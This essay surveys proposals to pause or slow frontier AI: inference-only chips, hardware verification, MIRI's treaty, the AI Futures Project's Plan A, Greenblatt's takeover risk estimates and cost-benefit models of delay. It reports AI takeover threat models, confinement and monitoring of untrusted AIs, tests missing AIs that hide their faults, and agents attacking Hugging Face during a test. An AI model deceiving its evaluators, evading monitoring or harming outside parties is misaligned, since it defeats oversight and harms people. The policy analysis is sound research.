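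In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause, which is meant to avoid this choice. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Running a model, called inference, uses its weights (the numbers set by training) without changing them, whereas training repeatedly updates each weight. According to Nautilus, coauthor Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, explained that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs, and could accept only models that had passed safety standards. He suggested a pause of about ten years.

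Such chips already exist on a small scale. The Toronto company Taalas sells one, the HC1, with the weights of a small Meta model etched permanently into its transistors. Taalas claims that it runs the model 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but AI Central's *Hardwired* found no independent tests. The chip also stores adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model's behavior, so even a hardwired model is not completely fixed. Companies now have little reason to buy a chip tied to one model because a better model soon comes out, but a pause would remove that problem.

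Governments would have to register and monitor the old chips until the new ones replaced them, because the old chips could still be used for training. Coauthor William Fithian, a statistician, told Nautilus that such expensive equipment leaves a long paper trail, partly because firms declare it to reduce their taxes. The plan also assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is pausing too.

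### Why a few suppliers matter

Governments could enforce a halt in chip production because very few companies can make the necessary equipment. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday trace the main bottlenecks in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed also published in English in Mint. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML gets its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Few countries supply refined rare earths, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places.

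*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips use, and that Taiwan's TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory and processor. It concludes that governments could halt production entirely if they had to, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home, but Fithian says it can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs components from abroad.

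*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if the world's compute keeps growing during a pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner. A ban on training alone would leave this problem open. The bottlenecks help because new chips would add capacity for inference but not for training. Factories would still be running, however, so inspectors would have to make sure that none of them switched back to making chips that can be used for training.

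### How long the hardware could hold

Eichengreen and colleagues think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Every gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips a cheater has to hide. If a forbidden run needs N chips today and the number needed falls by a factor of g each year, the same run will need N/gᵗ chips after t years.

According to *Is a pause enforceable?*, which announces a paper on enforcement, a pause seems enforceable as long as the largest forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip counts as one H100, a pause stays enforceable for log(N/10,000) ÷ log g years:

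| Yearly fall in chips needed | Run needing 100,000 chips today | Run needing 1 million chips today |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 1.26-fold | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |

Fithian says OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. He and his coauthors expect that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, so the relevant figure probably lies between the two columns. Neither column reaches five years at the historical trend of about threefold a year that Scher and colleagues cite.

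The table is too pessimistic about the hardwired pause in one respect, because it considers only whether inspectors could find a cluster. Anyone cheating would also have to obtain training chips after factories had stopped making them and owners had begun to retire the old ones. Efficiency might also improve more slowly, since researchers would have less hardware to test new methods on. But many existing models would still be running and could help people look for better algorithms. The 10,000-chip line is also uncertain. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* quotes the paper's caveat that even with 100,000 chips, nobody can completely rule out a hidden facility.

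### Whether limits on chips are enough

Scher and colleagues conclude that the world must restrict research as well as hardware. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's 10²⁴ run after a little over four years. Under MIRI's draft treaty, someone could then use 16 H100s for about a week, without telling anybody, to do what the treaty now bans. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable to monitor those even if monitoring would work.

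Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. An entirely different way of building AI might need far fewer chips. Inspectors who watched only hardware might get no warning of either kind of advance.

A model can also improve after training if it spends more computation on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10²⁴ if it reasons longer or makes many attempts. This possibility is a problem for MIRI's draft, because a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is right at its limit. It also matters for the hardwired pause, which would encourage cheap inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such techniques could weaken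 their treaty if governments delay.

Eichengreen and his coauthors rely on controls over chips, lithography machines and rare earths, and their op-ed proposes no ban on research. In Mint, they suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training chips for declared, transparent work. This would spare science many restrictions but give up some control over how long the pause lasts, since a discovery made in a preserve could help someone elsewhere break the pause.

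A research ban would have drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" and expect theirs to be somewhat broad within AI, though they hope the harm to other fields will be negligible. The ban might also obstruct alignment research, because researchers who want to make models safer often have to try new ways of training them. Much would depend on how generously the technical body granted exemptions.

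Verification might also intrude on ordinary users. One option in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is for software to scan everything people type into AI models and everything the models produce for signs of forbidden research. Because inference needs relatively few chips, scanning would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster, and it would miss research in a secret data center altogether. The research ban, which does more than any other part of MIRI's treaty to extend the treaty's life, is therefore also the hardest part for inspectors to check.

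### Who would want it

Both plans might favor the leading AI companies over their competitors. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' view that a slowdown could entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. Eichengreen and his coauthors concede in Mint that developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

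At least one of those companies does not want a halt. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The work on supply chains partly answers the claim that a halt is infeasible, but it assumes willing governments. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part, though he expects that a serious AI-enabled attack on infrastructure could change what governments consider reasonable. MIRI proposes to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as support grows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that prefers a slowdown to a shutdown, still lists MIRI's treaty among the deals worth negotiating with China.

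## Plan A: a verified slowdown by the United States and China

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes year by year a slowdown called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let each other check compliance. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

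The same group wrote AI 2027, a 2025 forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on both, discusses the new scenario in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compares this risk to Russian roulette, but defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues, who consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, would be unlikely to call the plan adequate.

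The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries behave realistically and try to thwart America when they have reason to. A critic can therefore object that China would never accept the deal, but the assumption that an American president would act wisely is deliberately idealized. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complains that it is hard to tell which other parts are recommendations and which are included for realism.

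### Finding and inspecting the chips

In the story, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028. The government sees that it is losing control of events, but it fears that China will take the lead if America slows down alone. The new president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. Alexander argues that China might do so because its leaders would share many American worries about disruption and catastrophe, and because they would be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

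The deal is designed for two governments that each expect the other to cheat. It begins with joint control of new AI chips. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make them, including Huawei and SMIC in China, to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to make sure they did.

Next, the governments would locate the chips already in use. Most of these are in data centers that need as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Sales records would lead to many of the others. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would then move these chips to licensed data centers, where each country's auditors could check the monitoring equipment in the other's facilities. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to get ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware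 would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

The missing 1.5% is a lot of computing power. Once the world has about 7 million chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, 1.5% of them is about 100,000, the low end of Fithian's estimate for training GPT-6 Astra. A cheater would probably have to split them among several sites to escape notice.

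MIRI's draft treaty would also gather chips at registered sites, but it would ban the training of more powerful models. Under Plan A, companies would keep training them and factories would keep making chips.

### A ceiling that rises and then stops

From the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train more capable models in the licensed data centers, up to a ceiling on their capabilities. The United States and China would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. People everywhere could use the models. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for access to the models, data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth.

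The ceiling on AI capabilities would stop rising in the mid-2030s, when AI would match the best human experts in practically every profession. Without the slowdown, it would have reached that level in 2030. Kokotajlo considers this a good place to stop because such AI is probably weak enough for people to control but strong enough to transform the economy. Huge numbers of these AIs would work on alignment. Nobody could be sure at first that they were trustworthy, so the plan relies on confining and monitoring them.

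Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that they could solve it in a few years with the help of a billion honest AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people. He is confident that three months would be too short, because tests might miss an AI that was hiding its faults, and researchers would probably have to stop and redo work several times on the way to superintelligence.

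During the halt, individual AIs would stop becoming more capable, but the number of AIs and robots would keep growing, and so would the economy. In the story, governments have to limit growth to about one doubling a year, partly to keep the peace. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's within ten years, which could start another arms race. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the government pays everyone a dividend from the sale of permits for computing power and robots.

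Many readers doubt these growth rates. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blogger's long survey of the responses, calls them overly optimistic but argues that the plan would still work with much slower growth. But slower growth could weaken the plan's political appeal. Alexander tells people who dislike any restraint on technology that Plan A would deliver more growth than they are hoping for without it. That argument depends on the forecast being roughly right.

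Around 2040, when people are confident that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few matters, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make policy. The AIs soon begin to build superintelligence, but Alexander says this happens so quickly only for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure of success, people should give them that long.

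### Why the slowdown has to end

MIRI would prepare for a halt lasting decades. Plan A aims to have alignment solved within a decade or two, on the grounds that the arrangement probably could not safely last much longer.

Alexander thinks the biggest danger is that the deal would collapse, as several arms control agreements have. If researchers had made little progress by then, the world would be back where it started. He also worries about the hidden 1.5% of chips. The authors calculate that if China used them for a secret military project, it would need somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

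Meanwhile, training would get cheaper. Once a computer like those universities own could train a dangerous AI, no government could verify that its rivals were complying, because anyone might be hiding a few such machines. Alexander says there are cheap ways to slow this trend, but stopping it entirely could require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic progress. He thinks the background risk alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the other dangers, but still decades rather than centuries.

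More efficient training would also help a secret project. If the number of chips needed for a given result kept falling threefold a year, as it has in the past, then after 3.8 years 1.5% of the world's chips could do as much as all of them could when the deal began. To delay that until year ten, governments would have to hold the improvement to about 1.5-fold a year. The paper's estimate could still be right, because matching the world's original capacity is not the same as building superintelligence, and a small project would have fewer people and chips for experiments. But the estimate depends heavily on governments slowing algorithmic progress.

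Plan A creates another danger by letting companies build more chips. If the deal collapsed, they could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had at that stage. Superintelligence might then arrive more abruptly than if nobody had slowed down. Tom Davidson, one of the plan's critics, calls this problem "dry tinder".

Plan A's solution is to let each country destroy the computing power its rival has added since the deal. Each might control a switch that disables the other's new chips. Alternatively, each country could put its new data centers somewhere the other could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, America might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Kyle Corbitt, another critic, cannot imagine Canadian voters allowing China to build thousands of data centers. Kokotajlo admits that disputes over who may destroy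 what could prevent a good deal. He is also sympathetic to limiting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, since companies would need a long time to build more chips if the deal collapsed.

Plan A allows the halt to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. This fits poorly with the plan's own case for finishing soon, which is that a longer halt makes it more likely that the deal will collapse or that a secret project will catch up. Plan A therefore works best if AIs can solve alignment in roughly a decade. If they need three decades, it faces the same dangers as a complete shutdown.

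### Publishing the research

Under Plan A, companies would have to reveal "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*. They would publish the designs of their models, their training methods and a record of what happens in their training data centers. Data centers that serve customers would be separate, to keep people's conversations with AI private.

Kokotajlo expects several benefits from this. Scientists everywhere could study the most advanced systems and look for dangerous practices. Governments could see what foreign companies were doing and object if they disliked it. Companies and presidents would also find it harder to abuse AI in secret. For example, an attempt by OpenAI to train its models to steer users gently toward its favorite political candidate would work much better if nobody knew about it.

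Publication would also help other companies and countries catch up, which the authors want because they fear a monopoly on advanced AI. Kokotajlo argues that a six-month lead matters much less if nobody can turn it into an intelligence explosion. Boaz Barak of OpenAI does not agree with everything in the plan but says he loves its emphasis on transparency and spreading AI widely.

Publishing the research would have large drawbacks. The leading companies would lose trade secrets on which much of their value depends, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Kokotajlo expects secret projects to get much of their progress from the open projects' published research, so the open projects could not stay safely ahead just by going faster. And although governments could destroy new chips if the deal collapsed, they could not make published algorithms secret again.

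Kokotajlo's coauthors were less committed to full transparency than he was. Some of them thought it would be nice to have but that ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagreed because he does not trust ordinary auditors. He describes one role-playing exercise in which the players limited compute without making the research public. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress over several years. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Roughly two exercises ended this way. They illustrate how the plan could fail without transparency, but they are weak evidence of how likely that is.

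### What one step up the ranking is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, co-wrote AI 2040. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks five situations by how much political will they require. With more political will, developers have more lead time for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
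| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute and little support | Little or none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A could be consistent with Greenblatt's 7%, because it may include catastrophes other than a takeover.

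The difference between A and E is 68 percentage points, an average of 17 for each of the four steps, but the steps need not be equally valuable. If each step removed the same share of the remaining risk, that share would be about 45%. The table below interpolates between Greenblatt's figures for A and E in both ways.

| Plan | Risk if each step removes 17 points | Risk if each step removes 45% of what remains |
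|---|---|---|
| E | 75% | 75% |
| D | 58% | 41% |
| C | 41% | 23% |
| B | 24% | 13% |
| A | 7% | 7% |

In the right-hand column, going from E to D removes 34 points, while going from B to A removes only 6. This pattern seems more natural, since a team that starts from nothing can deal with the easiest problems first. On Yudkowsky's log-odds scale, going from E to A amounts to 5.3 doublings of the odds of avoiding a takeover, or about 1.3 per step.

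For someone deciding where to work, the value of a step also depends on how likely they are to bring it about. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The figures in the right-hand column support this advice. A campaign that made the world 1 percentage point more likely to get Plan D instead of E would remove about six times as much risk as one that did the same for Plan A instead of B. If every step reduced risk by 17 percentage points, the two campaigns would be equally valuable, and his advice would have to rest on Plans C and D being easier to influence.

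These figures are one forecaster's judgments, and they reflect whole situations, not just the effect of extra time. A world that adopted Plan A would probably have more cautious companies and clearer evidence of danger than one that adopted Plan E, so giving a reckless company ten more years would not necessarily reduce the risk to 7%.

### The scenario's other plans

AI 2040 also describes alternatives to Plan A, and uses Greenblatt's letters for somewhat different plans. In its Plan D, companies race through an intelligence explosion as fast as they can. Plan C adds regulation, but only as much as America can adopt without losing its lead over China, which means a delay of a few months at most. In Plan B, America tries to gain more time by hindering Chinese AI projects, perhaps through sabotage.

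America might negotiate with China before resorting to any of these. In the short accounts of the three plans, the talks fail because America will not let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. These accounts suggest that American secrecy could prevent a deal as easily as Chinese ambition could.

Plan S is to shut everything down. As described, it would let people keep using existing models but stop anyone from creating new ones, much as MIRI's draft treaty would. Kokotajlo thinks that even then, the next 20 years would bring changes as large as the internet's, because people have barely begun to explore what existing models can do.

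He prefers Plan A mainly because he expects a shutdown to break down eventually. He also points out that a secret project could keep advancing during a shutdown. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the pace of the open projects to stay ahead of it. People would also get far more of the benefits of AI, which might make them more willing to support the deal.

Kokotajlo says that nobody really knows which plan will be politically feasible, and that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable. He also concedes that a shutdown might be even better than Plan A at preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

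### Whether AIs can be trusted to solve alignment

Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work. He expects people working on alignment with AI help to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but he expects that people would push ahead anyway.

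Soares does not consider the attempt hopeless. He can imagine an especially competent and lucky humanity noticing the warning signs and switching to Plan S. He thinks Plan S has a chance of working, so for him the main value of Plan A is that it might give world leaders evidence for a shutdown.

The survey of reactions calls this kind of objection strong. Plan A includes some protection against it. Outside scientists could challenge a mistaken conclusion because the research would be public, and governments could extend the halt if the evidence was unconvincing. But a billion AIs trained in similar ways may all make the same mistake. Whether outsiders could catch it depends on how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one, which is the question on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree.

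Kokotajlo's role-playing exercises offer some support for Soares's fear that people would ignore a warning. In one, AIs at several companies said they did not think they could align their successors, and they recommended a pause. The people playing the chief executives told the AIs to go faster, saying they had to win. But the companies in that exercise were racing, and Plan A would remove much of the pressure to win.

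Roughly ten of about 100 exercises started from an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the others, though not always well. In one, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

### Whether governments would sign and inspections would work

The exercises cannot show that governments would agree to Plan A, because the organizers told the players to assume that governments had agreed. China might not. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence with America but "run-the-table dominance and control" of the most critical technologies. A government with that aim might still accept an enforced tie if it expected to lose, as Alexander suggests. It would have less reason to accept if it expected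 to catch up or thought it could cheat.

America might be no more willing. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and that the organization wrongly assumes this will change by 2028. The commenter also asks why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies instead of nationalizing them. This is a good question, because nationalization might appeal to voters who dislike AI companies and would not require China's consent.

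Kokotajlo responds to such doubts by arguing that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are poor at predicting what will be feasible once AI has changed the world. He may be right, but that is no reason to expect politics to shift toward Plan A in particular. Greenblatt thinks the plan is unlikely to happen, but that verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest badly.

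Some steps would not need a treaty. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. For example, he suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

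AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the two countries could verify a deal without the futuristic technology that other skeptics think inspectors would need to make it cheat-proof. They could instead give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would avoid waiting for new monitoring equipment, but companies would have to let auditors acting for a foreign rival see their most valuable secrets. It also would not reveal a project at an undeclared site. Several of the role-playing exercises ended with America, China or both running such a project on a small number of smuggled chips, and the players ran out of time before they could find out whether it would succeed.

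Finally, some critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. The survey's author expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A, because it would require large sacrifices to slow AI progress that was already slow enough.

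## How long a delay is worth: cost-benefit calculations

MIRI would prepare for a halt lasting decades, and Plan A aims for about one decade. Both figures rest on judgments about how hard alignment is and how long a deal could last. Some economists and philosophers have instead tried to calculate the best delay by comparing the benefits of another year of safety research with the losses from another year without superintelligence.

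### A model with three numbers

A small model shows how the comparison works. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are invented. Let p be the chance that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if developers launched it today. After a delay of T years, safety research has reduced that chance to p·e^(−T/τ). The number τ (tau) measures how slowly the research works, since the risk falls by 63% every τ years. Meanwhile, the world runs a background risk of h a year from causes such as war and pandemics. The model assumes that a safe superintelligence would end this risk. The chance of avoiding both kinds of catastrophe is then:

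(1 − p·e^(−T/τ)) · e^(−hT)

A longer delay raises the first factor and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

τ · ln[p(1 + hτ)/(hτ)]

If this is negative, the best delay is zero. The table uses τ = 5 years.

| Initial AI risk (p) | Background risk (h) | Best delay | AI risk left at launch | Chance of avoiding catastrophe without delay | With the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
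| 30% | 0.2% a year | 17 years | 1% | 70% | 96% |
| 30% | 2% a year | 6 years | 9% | 70% | 81% |
| 2% | 0.2% a year | 3.5 years | 1% | 98% | 98.3% |
| 2% | 2% a year | None | 2% | 98% | 98% |

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says a delay has gone on too long once the falling risk from AI meets the growing risk from other sources. In this model, the best length of delay depends on how much each risk changes in a year. With the numbers in the first row, the two totals meet after about 12.5 years, but waiting remains worthwhile until year 17, when another year would add as much background risk as the AI risk it removed.

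Within a broad range, the exact length of the delay makes little difference. In the first row, any delay between 10 and 30 years gives at least a 94% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 70% without a delay and a best possible 96%.

The AI risk left at launch depends on h and τ but not on p, because a higher initial risk is offset by a longer wait. The best delay can therefore fall short of an adequate response. With a background risk of 2% a year, the best policy still leaves a 9% chance of catastrophe, which Bengio would reject outright. Binder reached a similar conclusion with an earlier model of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

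Slower research lengthens the best delay only up to a point. With p = 30% and h = 0.2%, the best delay is 5 years if τ is 1 year and about 60 years if τ is 50. If τ is more than about 214 years, the best delay is zero, because research is too slow to justify the wait. Slow research is a reason for a long delay only if the initial risk is high enough. With p = 90% and τ = 50 years, which is roughly how MIRI sees the problem, the best delay is about 115 years.

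### Counting only people now alive

The background risk in the first row may be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast for rapid AI progress, the median chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 5 percentage points higher for all causes than for AI alone. Attributing the difference to other causes gives a background risk of about 0.07% a year, though subtracting medians is a rough method. With p = 30% and τ = 5 years, the best delay would then be 22 years.

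In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at much shorter delays because he considers only the interests of people already alive (a "person-affecting view"). For them, the main danger of waiting is death from age and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore the old to health. He compares developing it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in the operation but will certainly die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

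Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption of extreme longevity. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

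He then allows for waiting while research reduces the risk. His formula replaces h in the one above with the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year (1 in 40) and includes a small correction for deaths that continue after a successful launch. With p = 30% and τ = 5 years, the best delay falls from 17 years to about 5. The table gives some of the results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
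|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom then varies how much a year of life is worth. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the table gives a best delay of 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before it, the best delay rises to 11.3 years, because the centuries they stand to gain count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. If extra years also matter less to people who already expect many, it rises to 8.4 years.

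In that last version, the best policy is to launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer wait, would reject that, but Bostrom could answer that most people alive today would die during that wait.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay.

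### When to pause

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they have AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it at full scale, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can experiment on the real system and use it to assist them.

In his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and research reduces it by 5% a year in the meantime, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If developers could also get to AGI sooner, it would be best to build it at once and launch it 1.3 years later, which is nearly the opposite of what MIRI's treaty would require.

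These pauses depend heavily on the assumed periods of faster research. Bostrom reports results for 56 combinations of scenario and initial risk, and pausing is best in 44 of them. In 32 of those 44, the best pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. Nobody has measured the lengths of these periods, so the advice is no more reliable than the guesses about them.

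The guess is defensible. Plan A also halts late so that AIs can help with alignment, though it allows about a decade for this work. But a late pause means keeping a dangerous system around while people study it, and such a system can do harm before anyone deploys it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Bostrom's model leaves out this harm because it counts the risk from a system only when developers launch it.

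Bostrom also considers safety tests that a system is more likely to fail the more dangerous it is. The best policy is then a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. When AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, good results allow an earlier launch, and the average pause falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years. All of this assumes that the people in charge would act on the results, which Soares doubts.

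Bostrom thinks some ways of pausing are safer than others. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead time, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide prohibition could last longer, but he shares the worry that it might become permanent or lead to tyranny. He concedes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead. That lead would, by his figures, cover the first 0.3 years of very fast research but probably not the year that follows.

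### Richer lives and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. Using AI for another year is therefore worthwhile at first, because the 10% gain in consumption exceeds the expected loss of 6% (1% of six years' consumption).

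As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra consumption. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. When that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is as bad from the start as a 12% loss of consumption, and they should not use AI at all.

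Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble that might kill everyone at the outset. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and life expectancy may also double from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Same lifespan | Doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% |
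| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, greater wealth alone justifies little risk. Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% limit only to 7.1%, because wealth can raise well-being only so far. Longer lives make far more difference because they directly offset the risk of death. For both Jones and Bostrom, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not long-lived has much less reason to hurry.

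Both authors treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people disagree, and that counting extinction as worse could lead to stricter limits.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If their lives count, the deaths of people now alive are a tiny share of what is at stake, and the background risk that matters is again the small yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future. In the illustration, counting future generations lengthens the best delay from about 5 years to 17 or more. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

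More surprisingly, Jones finds that lowering the discount rate, which gives future people more weight, can raise the largest acceptable risk as well as lower it. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, that risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans don't change, as one would expect, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI also doubles life expectancy. Every later generation would enjoy the longer lives, and there would also be more people, since Jones holds the birth rate constant. The 91% is somewhat extreme. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, he finds that doubling everyone's lifespan is worth at most a 50% risk.

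The high limits come from considering only two options, using AI now or never using it. If people could wait 20 years for a safer AI, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives and would be more likely to exist, so concern for the future favors waiting. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out this option and spending on safety. He has since made a separate calculation for safety spending, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). Houlden added safety progress during a pause to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024). After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

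Many readers objected to Bostrom's decision to leave future people out of the calculation. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Others pointed out that existing people want their children to live and humanity to continue, so even a calculation confined to their interests should include these wishes.

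Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it is worth working out what each serious moral view implies. He agreed that concern for children favors a longer delay but noted that people also love their parents, who have less time left. This reply addresses the ages of people in a family but not the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom said belongs in a separate analysis.

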